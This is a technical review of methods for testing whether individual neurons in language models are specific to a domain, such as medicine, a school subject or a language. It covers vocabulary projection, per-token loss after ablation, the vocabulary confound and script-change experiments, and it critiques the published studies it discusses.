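The tokens that activate a neuron can be quite different from the tokens whose prediction it changes. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be active at the end of "the patient was given" and make drug names more likely to come next. A list of the tokens that activate it would include "given", which appears in every kind of text. Only a list of the predictions it changes, such as "morphine" and "insulin", would connect the neuron with medicine.

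Gurnee and colleagues describe real neurons of this kind that are active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lower-case ones. Among capitalised tokens, the probability increases most for sentence openers such as "Finally" and "However", while chemical symbols and proper names become less likely. A few lower-case tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", become more likely, which suggests that the neurons also help predict web addresses.

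The same output can also be useful in several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied neurons that each promote a particular next token. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number". It activates in some contexts about chart positions ("peaked at number one") and in others about identification ("passport number"). An experimenter who tested it only on music journalism might wrongly conclude that it is specific to music.

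Gerstner and Schütze compare the direction a neuron detects with the direction it writes. The two can be similar, unrelated or roughly opposite. If they are roughly opposite, a neuron that detects a likely medical term could make that term less likely, but it would still count as a medical neuron based on its activation statistics.

### Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix is the table of weights that converts the final residual stream into token scores, or logits. It has one vector $u_t$ for each token type $t$. Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output vector by this matrix, which gives one number per token type:

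$$z_{i,t} = u_t \cdot w_{\text{out},i}$$

Sorting these numbers puts the tokens that neuron $i$ raises at the top and those it lowers at the bottom. The calculation needs only the model's weights. If nothing else changes its output, the neuron adds $a_i z_{i,t}$ to the logit of token $t$. With an activation of 2 and a projection of 0.4 for "morphine", it adds 0.8 and multiplies the odds of "morphine" against an unaffected token by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. With an activation of −2, it divides the odds by the same factor. Activations can be negative in gated models, so the neuron can also lower the tokens at the top of the list and raise those at the bottom.

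Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it is best to first subtract the neuron's average projection over the whole vocabulary. To score a domain, one can then average the projections of its typical tokens and compare the result with another domain's average.

A list of top tokens always exists, even for a neuron that affects all tokens about equally. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis to measure how far a few tokens stand out from the rest:

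$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections over the vocabulary. A normal distribution scores zero, and a neuron that strongly affects a few tokens scores far higher. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median of these neurons scored higher than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

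Most neurons mix several concepts, so a short list of a neuron's top tokens can leave some of them out. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into components by searching for vectors that are close to the original but have a more peaked projection onto the vocabulary. They mask the main tokens of each vector they find and search again, up to 50 times. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, they removed one component from a neuron's output vector and had the model describe what remained. The component's tokens appeared 87–90% less often in the descriptions, while removing a different component made them appear 14–24% more often. A neuron could therefore have a component for drug names even if they are missing from the top of its overall token list.

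### Measuring the loss token by token

The second measurement ablates the neuron and records the change in loss at every position of a text. If $\ell_n$ is the loss on the token that follows position $n$, the change is

$$\delta_n = \ell_n(\text{ablated}) - \ell_n(\text{intact})$$

The experimenter groups these changes by the token being predicted. In the invented example, the change at "given" belongs to "morphine", the word that follows. Grouping by the current token instead would file it under "given" and hide the connection with drugs. If token type $t$ makes up a fraction $f_t$ of the predicted tokens in domain $d$, and its average change is $\bar\delta_t$, the damage to the domain is

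$$D(S,d) = \sum_t f_t\,\bar\delta_t$$

So the single number in a damage matrix is a weighted average, and the token breakdown shows where it comes from.

The two measurements can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose the neuron adds 0.8 to the logit of every drug name. If the model assigns 50% probability to a drug name coming next, removing the neuron lowers that to 31% and raises the loss on the right drug by 0.48 nats. If the model assigns 99%, the loss rises by only 0.012 nats. The projection is the same in both cases, but removing the neuron raises the loss much more when the context leaves the next token uncertain.

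Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes, rather than the changes themselves, catches influence that would otherwise cancel out, but it doesn't separate changes that hurt a prediction from changes that help it. A test of whether a neuron is necessary needs the signed average, though it is easy to report both.

### Damage from commas and option letters

Suppose removing a candidate set raises the average loss on medical exam text by 0.050 nats. These invented figures are for 10,000 predicted tokens:

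| Predicted token | Occurrences | Mean rise in loss | Total rise | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 600 | 0.400 | 240 | 48% |
| Option letters | 400 | 0.600 | 240 | 48% |
| Medical terms | 1,000 | 0.012 | 12 | 2.4% |
| All others | 8,000 | 0.001 | 8 | 1.6% |

Ablation raises the total loss by 500 nats over 10,000 tokens, an average of 0.050 nats per token. Commas and option letters make up a tenth of the text but account for 96% of the increase. The model predicts medical terms almost as well as it did before ablation.

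The same set could still look specific to medicine. If the comparison domain were court judgments, with 500 commas per 10,000 tokens and no answer options, the same rises per token would average about 0.021 nats across the text. The damage on medical text would then be 2.4 times as large, mostly because the medical text is an exam. A damage matrix can't show this because it has only one number for each domain.

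### School subjects and common neurons

Option letters are a difficulty in Chen and colleagues' study of school subjects. They took 552 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography, and instructed the chat version of Llama-2-7B to answer with only a letter. They used three versions of the prompt for each question and shuffled the options.

Their selection method gives each question its own small set of neurons, about 13 on average. It multiplies the stepwise attribution score described earlier by

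$$\log\frac{|C|}{c_i+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions and $c_i$ is the number for which neuron $i$ scores highly. With 552 questions, a neuron that scores highly on five gets a multiplier of 4.5, and one that scores highly on 275 gets 0.7. Finally, Chen and colleagues discard "common neurons", which score highly on more than 30% of questions.

Vocabulary projection shows which tokens some of these common neurons promote. One promotes "in", "and" and "to", another promotes full stops, commas and brackets, and a third promotes the names of months. Two others promote the letters B and C. All of the published examples are in the model's last two layers, where a neuron's output goes through little or no further processing before it reaches the unembedding matrix.

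To test specificity, Chen and colleagues doubled the selected neurons' activations or set them to zero, then measured the percentage change in the probability of the right answer. The probability change ratio (PCR) compares the average change on the related questions with the average on questions from unrelated fields:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = \frac{|\text{mean change, related}|}{|\text{mean change, unrelated}|}$$

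Removing the common neurons from the sets increased the ratio from 2.8 to 4.4 for doubling and from 1.8 to 5.6 for zeroing. In the extended version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also give the changes behind those ratios:

| Intervention | Common neurons | Related | Unrelated | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | Kept | +919% | +328% | 2.8 |
| Doubling | Removed | +77% | +18% | 4.4 |
| Zeroing | Kept | −59% | −34% | 1.8 |
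| Zeroing | Removed | −28% | −5% | 5.6 |

With zeroing, leaving out the common neurons reduced the damage to related and unrelated questions by about 30 percentage points each, which is good evidence that those neurons were general. The gap between the two kinds of question hardly changed, going from 26 points to 23. With doubling, leaving out the common neurons shrank the effect on related questions to a twelfth of its former size, and the gap fell from 591 points to 60.

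These percentages are relative to the starting probability, so a rise from 2% to 40% counts as +1,900%, while a rise from 60% to 90% counts as only +50%. A few questions on which the model gave the right letter very little probability could therefore account for most of the +919%. The averages for zeroing are easier to trust because zeroing can't lower a probability by more than 100%.

A high ratio could also mean that the neurons are specific to one question about electrons rather than to biology as a whole. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a question's neurons on that question and on questions from other fields, but not on other questions in the same subject. When the researchers pooled the neurons for each subject, any two subjects shared 35–49% of them, even after the common neurons had been removed. The overlap for six languages was only 2–13%.

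The study's closest equivalent to a test on new questions used about 20 questions per subject. The researchers calculated how sensitive each option letter's probability was to the subject's pooled neurons, and chose the letter with the largest total sensitivity. This picked the right answer for 96% of biology questions, 67% of chemistry questions and 89% of geography questions, close to the model's ordinary accuracy. But they had replaced the wrong options with options from other subjects, so a biology question could be answered just by recognising which option was about biology. The result therefore supports a link between the neurons and the subject more than one with knowledge of the facts.

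Every prediction in these experiments is an option letter, even though the method is meant for long answers. A neuron that promotes B helps when B is the right answer and hurts otherwise. Across unrelated questions whose right answers vary, those effects would partly cancel and make the neuron look specific to its own question. Shuffling the options reduces this risk, because such a neuron then scores highly only on the prompts where B is right, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they kept still represent option letters. Scoring each token of a written answer would show whether the other neurons affect the language of the subject.

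### Neurons with no readable list

Vocabulary projection revealed little about the subject neurons themselves. Most of them are in the middle layers, where their top tokens included "textt", "archivi", "Kontrola" and "totalité". Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons have no clear meaning in terms of the vocabulary. An unreadable token list isn't evidence against a domain label, because a middle-layer neuron may affect the output through later neurons rather than by promoting words directly.

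A readable list can also be misleading in early layers, where *From Input to Output* reports that projections often repeat the activating tokens. If an early neuron is active on "insulin" and its projection lists "insulin", the projection may add no new information, and it doesn't show that the neuron makes the model predict "insulin". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures this overlap for sparse-autoencoder features by counting how many of the tokens that most activate a feature also appear at the top of its projection. A high score suggests that the feature represents its input.

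In the middle layers, neither kind of list reliably described what the features did to the output, so *From Input to Output* changes a feature's activation and records which tokens' scores rise or fall. The same test works for neurons. Unlike projection, it includes the effects of later layers, and unlike the loss, it covers every token the model might have chosen. But the results depend on the texts in which the experimenter makes the change.

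### Effects through the final normalisation

Even a last-layer neuron can have a large effect that its projection doesn't show, because its output also affects the final normalisation, the rescaling step that accounts for some self-repair. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "entropy neurons" that act through this step. Their output vectors are long but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix has about a dozen such directions out of 768. A neuron that writes in one of these directions barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks all the other contributions.

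If the top token leads the only other likely token by 2.0 logits, its probability is 88%. Dividing the logits by an extra 1.25 cuts the lead to 1.6 and the probability to 83%, but the top token stays the same. To measure this effect, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it at its original value. The two results were similar for 100 random neurons but very different for six entropy neurons, where in some cases fixing the scale removed most of the effect on the loss.

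The same study describes "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Their effect on the loss could differ between domains simply because one domain has more rare words. A projection would help identify these neurons by showing a pattern across the whole vocabulary instead of a group of medical terms.

### French and German neurons in small models

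The clearest cases of single neurons with large effects on one domain come from small Pythia models, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French text, Go code and US patent documents. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on text from its own domain and barely changed the loss on other text. The Go neuron is active on "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, so it can't simply be detecting that word.

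Removing one neuron raised the loss by an average of 8% per French sequence in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller. The computation may be spread over more neurons, in which case removing them one at a time from a large model will rarely have a large effect.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, examined a German neuron in the same 70-million-parameter model. Replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German parliamentary debates by over 10%. The neuron had a large direct effect, measured with all later layers held at their original activations, and a large indirect effect through those layers.

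Vocabulary projection captures the neuron's direct effect. Its average boost is large for 188 common German tokens and close to zero for 188 common English tokens. The indirect effect comes through later neurons that complete particular German three-token sequences only when the German neuron is active. Removing the German neuron more than doubled the loss on a collection of these sequences. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences that depended heavily on the neuron, so the size of the increase isn't typical of German, but it shows an effect that projection alone would have missed.

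Checkpoints saved during training show that a neuron can detect German without helping much to predict it. By the 13th checkpoint, the neuron already distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.9. At the 20th, ablating it raised the German loss by only 0.4%, and the effect passed 10% around the 100th. Another 229 neurons were good German detectors at some point in training, many of them only briefly. For most of these, ablating the neuron alone had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, although other neurons could have compensated in some cases.

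### Rare words and controls within one text

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, applied single-neuron ablation to rare and common tokens, two groups that cut across domains. In several Pythia and GPT-2 models, they replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in loss on about 25,000 tokens of web text, separately for each group. About 1% of neurons had an unusually large influence on rare tokens, more than the smooth decline across the next-ranked neurons would predict. They found no such set of neurons for common tokens.

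A neuron from that group could easily be mistaken for a medical one if the medical text has more rare words than the comparison text. The absolute change also can't show whether the neuron helps or hurts prediction. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a related study, separates neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them. Removing a suppressing neuron might improve the prediction of drug names, but if a neuron is necessary for medical text, removing it should make prediction worse.

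Comparing two predictions within one input avoids many differences between datasets. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this with a model trained to solve Sudoku. The researchers used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and ablated the neuron or neurons associated with one cell. The correct digit's logit for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the correct digit's logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. A similar test of the invented neuron would use medical sentences that contain both drug names and diseases. If ablation worsened only the predictions of drug names, "drug names after a verb of giving" would be a more accurate label than "medicine".

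## Telling a domain apart from its vocabulary

Because domains use different words, a neuron that responds to a single word can look selective for a whole domain, as the "school" neuron did for education texts. This is the vocabulary confound. For example, if "acid" makes up 5% of the tokens in a collection of chemistry texts and 0.5% in a collection of recipes, a neuron that responds only to "acid" will be active on ten times the share of tokens in the chemistry texts.

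A neuron like this can also pass an ablation test. If removing it raises the loss by 0.5 nats whenever "acid" is the next token, the average loss rises by 0.025 nats on chemistry and 0.0025 nats on cooking. The average increase is ten times as large on chemistry, so the neuron looks highly specific to that domain, even though removing it raises the loss on each "acid" by the same amount in both.

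### Splitting a difference in firing rates

A neuron's firing rate in a domain, $p_d$, is its activation probability there. Let $f_{t,d}$ be the fraction of the domain's tokens that are of type $t$, and $q_{t,d}$ the neuron's coverage of that type within the domain. Then

$$p_d = \sum_t f_{t,d}\, q_{t,d}$$

Two domains $A$ and $B$ can have different firing rates because they use words at different frequencies, or because the neuron responds differently to the same words. Using averages as weights, the gap splits exactly into those two parts:

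$$p_A - p_B = \underbrace{\sum_t (f_{t,A} - f_{t,B})\,\frac{q_{t,A} + q_{t,B}}{2}}_{\text{vocabulary}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \frac{f_{t,A} + f_{t,B}}{2}\,(q_{t,A} - q_{t,B})}_{\text{context}}$$

Two hypothetical neurons are both active on 80% of the occurrences of "acid" in chemistry texts and on 1% of tokens other than "acid". In recipes, the first is also active on 80% of the occurrences of "acid", but the second is active on only 10%.

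| | Active on 80% in recipes | Active on 10% in recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, chemistry | 0.04950 | 0.04950 |
| Firing rate, cooking | 0.01395 | 0.01045 |
| Gap | 0.03555 | 0.03905 |
| Vocabulary part | 0.03555 | 0.01980 |
| Context part | 0 | 0.01925 |

For the first neuron, the whole gap comes from vocabulary. For the second, "acid" adds 0.045 × 0.45 = 0.02025 to the vocabulary part and the other tokens subtract 0.00045, which leaves 0.0198. The context part is 0.0275 × 0.7, or about 0.0193. The two neurons' total gaps are nearly the same size, so a selection method that only compares firing rates would hardly distinguish them.

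The even split for the second neuron depends on the choice of weights. Vocabulary would account for 91% of the gap if the frequency differences were weighted by the chemistry rates instead of the averages, but only 10% if they were weighted by the cooking rates. The averages are a reasonable compromise, but the whole range is worth reporting. Vocabulary accounts for all of the first neuron's gap whatever the weights.

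A large context part doesn't prove that a neuron responds to the subject. The second neuron might fire on "acid" after "sulphuric" but not after "citric", which would mean it responds to a two-word phrase. The same calculation works for ablation, using the average rise in loss on each token type instead of the firing rate.

### Moving words into other contexts

An experimenter can also insert a domain's words into text from outside that domain. Ma and colleagues did this for sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations best separated worked reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into 64-token pieces of ordinary text.

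Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. That range includes rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues kept the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. If we count only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range for their three main models is 23–66%, still a lot for features that were supposed to represent reasoning.

The researchers used a language model to examine 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. The model wrote ordinary text that activated the features and reworded the reasoning so that they did not activate. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a reasoning feature. That standard is strict, and a feature that fails it may still respond to a mix of reasoning and a few common phrases.

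For the acid neuron, the equivalent test would insert "acid" into recipes that don't contain it. But inserted words can make a text unnatural, and a neuron might respond to that. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, avoided this problem by using existing sentences with words that have two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They compared feed-forward activations at the same word with different meanings, and at different words with the same meaning.

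In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The advantage of the shared word was largest in early layers. In GPT-2, it fell from 74% to 29% of the difference between the most and least similar kinds of pair. Candidate neurons in early layers are therefore more likely than those in late layers to respond to a domain's vocabulary rather than to the domain itself.

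Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced neurons' activations with their means in GPT-2, using 53 words and equal numbers of neurons in each group. These are the changes in perplexity on sentences with each meaning:

| Neurons removed | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active on the word in either meaning | −0.07 | +0.17 |
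| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing neurons that respond to the word in either meaning did little harm, so a neuron can follow a word closely without being needed to predict the text around it. The evidence that the other neurons are specific to one meaning is strong only for the second meaning. The 0.55 rise for the first meaning is smaller than the drop caused by removing random neurons.

### Domains compared on the same tokens

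Zhou and colleagues tested whether vocabulary explains why they had selected different neurons for different domains. They split each of their nine groups of text in half and kept only the token types that occur in all 18 halves. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 types qualified, covering 9–16% of token positions. They then added up each neuron's contribution at those positions alone, selected the top 6.25% of neurons again, and measured how many neurons each pair of sets shared.

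| Model | Same domain, all tokens | Different domains, all tokens | Same domain, shared tokens | Different domains, shared tokens | Gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6 | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% | 91% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% | 88% |
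| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 74% |

Different domains had more neurons in common when the comparison covered only shared tokens, so some of the original difference probably came from vocabulary. But a gap of 37 to 43 percentage points remained. If each neuron's contribution depended only on the current token, and every domain used these tokens in the same proportions, the gap would nearly disappear.

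The result therefore counts against the simplest token-based account of specialisation, which came from research on whole experts. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that their model's router sends each token to the same few experts whatever the context. Different languages mostly use different tokens, so such a router can seem to assign experts to languages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue more generally that routing follows the geometry of a model's internal states, which needn't match human categories unless training encourages it. *OLMoE* measures how strongly a token is tied to an expert by the share of the token's occurrences that are routed to that expert. Computing this share separately for each domain would show how much routing also depends on context.

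The small number of shared types limits what the neuron result can show. Zhou and colleagues don't name them, but a type that occurs in English conversation, Chinese exams and program code is probably a punctuation mark, a digit or a line break. The test therefore shows that domains differ in which neurons contribute most on tokens like commas, but not that the neurons originally selected for medicine would still be selected if medical words were equally common in every domain. Some of those neurons may respond only to drug names, so they wouldn't be selected on shared tokens. Comparing that selection with the one made on all tokens would show how many neurons drop out.

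Zhou and colleagues also didn't equalise how often each shared token type occurs across domains. Suppose commas are 70% of the shared tokens in one domain and 20% in another. A neuron that responds only to commas could be selected in the first domain and missed in the second, although it responds to every comma in the same way. This is still a vocabulary effect, and giving each token type equal weight in every domain would remove it.

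Attention copies information from earlier positions, so even commas in a perfectly balanced set would carry information about other words. A neuron that is active on a comma after "insulin" may be responding to that word rather than to the subject. Separating the subject from nearby vocabulary would require matching the earlier words as well.

The average also includes some very easy comparisons. Of the 36 pairs of text groups, 20 compare Chinese with something else or code with English, and only 15 compare two kinds of English text, such as medicine and mathematics. Repeating the test on those 15 pairs alone would make it harder and leave far more shared types to work with, including "the", "of" and many ordinary verbs.

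The 74–91% of the gap that remained is not an estimate of how much of the gap comes from context, because both overlaps rose when the tokens changed and the two comparisons cover different positions in the text.

### The same language in another script

Chinese and English share very few tokens, so there are almost none on which to compare a neuron's firing rates in the two languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues got around this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by changing how a language is written. They took the same sentences in 11 languages and used a standard program to convert the non-Latin scripts to Latin letters, with and without accents. For example, the Hindi greeting नमस्ते becomes "namastē" or "namaste".

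Romanising a text replaces nearly all its tokens but keeps its words, grammar and word order. In a separate experiment, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps most of the tokens but destroys the grammar. They used the activation-entropy method to select language neurons again for each version. If these neurons represented a language independently of how it is written, romanising should hardly change which ones are selected.

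They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Between native and romanised text, it was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Between normal and shuffled text, it was about 0.60. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 20%, 40% and 75% of their neurons, respectively.

The romanised text didn't activate the English neurons either; its overlap with English was near zero. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between native and romanised text rose to about 0.3 and then fell again. Verma and colleagues conclude that language neurons mainly encode a language's written form, particularly its script.

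One objection is that the models may not have understood the romanised text. A model that doesn't recognise romanised Hindi as Hindi has no reason to activate its Hindi neurons. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate into English, and scored the results on how closely their meaning matched a reference translation:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Llama-3.2-1B, romanised | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised |
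|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

They take these scores as proof that the low overlap doesn't come from a lack of understanding. That's convincing for Russian in the larger model, where romanising lowered the scores only a little and the neuron sets still differed, but not for Korean or for most languages in the smaller model. Overlap was also higher in the model that understood romanised text better, as one would expect if understanding mattered.

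A less obvious problem is that Verma and colleagues reran the whole selection on romanised text, which changed the comparison languages too. The English text was already in Latin letters and didn't change, yet some neurons counted as English only in the native-script run. They must have dropped out because the other languages had changed, and some of the turnover among Hindi neurons probably has the same cause. Measuring how often the original Hindi neurons are active on romanised Hindi would avoid the problem.

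### Ablating the script-dependent neurons

Verma and colleagues then divided each language's neurons into those selected in both scripts and those selected only in the native script. They replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with averages from English text, and those of English neurons with averages from Hindi. These are the resulting perplexities divided by the intact model's, averaged over 100 sentences:

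| Text | Neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Selected in both scripts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English | Selected in native script only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Hindi | Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Hindi | Selected in native script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

In the Llama models, replacing equal numbers of random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00. The native-script neurons therefore had a much larger effect than random neurons or neurons selected in both scripts. But the effect went in opposite directions in the two models, and a Hindi perplexity of 0.31 times its normal value would ordinarily mean the ablation made the model much better at Hindi.

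Verma and colleagues read the ablated model's output and attribute the fall to its often switching from Hindi to fluent English. English is easier for the model to predict, so it gets a lower perplexity. If the model's Hindi averaged a perplexity of 20, for example, fluent English at 6.2 would give the ratio of 0.31. Llama-3-8B sometimes switched to other languages, such as Bengali, which the researchers suggest is why its perplexity rose instead.

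This explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text that the model wrote itself. On a fixed Hindi sentence, a model predicting English would give the Hindi tokens less probability, so perplexity would rise. The published ratios and differences also imply that the intact Llama-3.2-1B had an average perplexity of about 2,350 on English, while Qin and colleagues measured 17.9 for the same model. Different test sentences are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and a model's own fluent output should have low perplexity. The scoring may contain an error, so the output samples are better evidence of language switching than the ratios.

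The shuffling experiment has a different weakness. Here Verma and colleagues set neurons to zero if the method had selected them on both normal and shuffled text. The ratios for random neurons are in brackets:

| Text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
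| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |

Removing the selected neurons made both Llama models worse at Hindi and Chinese, by much more than random removal explains. The Gemma results are hard to use because removing one random set of neurons cut Chinese perplexity to 0.15 times its normal value, while removing another, matched to a different group of neurons, raised it to 3.15 times normal. A change of similar size from removing the selected neurons therefore means little.

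Neurons that the method selected only on normal text had weaker effects in the Llama models, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons least sensitive to surface changes matter most. Set size may explain part of the difference, because with an overlap of 0.60, the neurons common to both versions outnumber those found only on normal text by about three to one. The conclusion also doesn't fit the romanisation results for Llama, where the neurons insensitive to script had the smallest effects.

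In the output samples, Llama-3.2-1B sometimes changed script in the middle of a Hindi word when it ran without the neurons common to normal and shuffled text. It began the name "Lockwood" in Devanagari, the Hindi script, and finished it in Latin letters. Removing random neurons didn't cause this, so these neurons probably help the model keep to one script. Verma and colleagues tested each set of neurons only on its own language, so their results don't show whether these are specific to Hindi.

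### When vocabulary is part of the domain

Other experiments show that models do represent much of a text's content independently of its script. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a model's training data will include plenty of both. In Gemma models, the sets of sparse-autoencoder features activated by the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The similarity was about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and about 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

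This is compatible with the low overlap for language neurons. Karne compared every feature active at the end of a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compared only units selected for telling languages apart. A model could use mostly the same units for both scripts and still have a small group that depends on the script.

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found in *The Latin Substrate* that script can change separately from content. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a romanised Hindi prompt and replaced the outputs of five attention heads with the same heads' outputs on the Devanagari version of the prompt. When they did this throughout the answer, the model always wrote in Devanagari. Adding a direction to the residual stream also switched the script and left the meaning largely intact. Some "Hindi neurons" may therefore help the model spell Hindi rather than understand it.

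The results of the shared-token test and the romanisation test are also compatible. Zhou and colleagues found that different neurons contributed most when the same tokens appeared in a different domain. Verma and colleagues found that changing the tokens within a language also changed which neurons were selected. Both results would follow if neurons respond to combinations of token and context. The studies select different kinds of neurons, since the entropy method favours those that are active on most of a language's tokens, while Zhou and colleagues' score can select a neuron that contributes strongly on just a few. Applying both selection methods to romanised Chinese would show whether the choice of method matters.

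Whether vocabulary counts as a confound depends on what the domain label means. If "Chinese neurons" means neurons that help a model read and write Chinese text, they should respond to Chinese characters. The characters are a confound if the label means neurons for Chinese grammar, or for the language in any written form. Removing Tang and colleagues' Chinese neurons also damaged the model's Japanese, so "Chinese characters" may be a better label for some of them.

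Armstrong and colleagues' contrast between languages and school subjects may likewise reflect how the domains are written more than how the model organises knowledge.

Technical terms are part of a domain like chemistry, but they don't define it. A recipe can mention citric acid without being about chemistry, and the question "Why does vinegar fizz when it touches baking soda?" is about chemistry but uses no technical terms. A set of chemistry neurons should matter more for answering the question than for predicting the recipe. If ablating the set makes the model worse at predicting the names of compounds in both chemistry texts and recipes, but doesn't change its answer about vinegar, the neurons are specific to chemical vocabulary.
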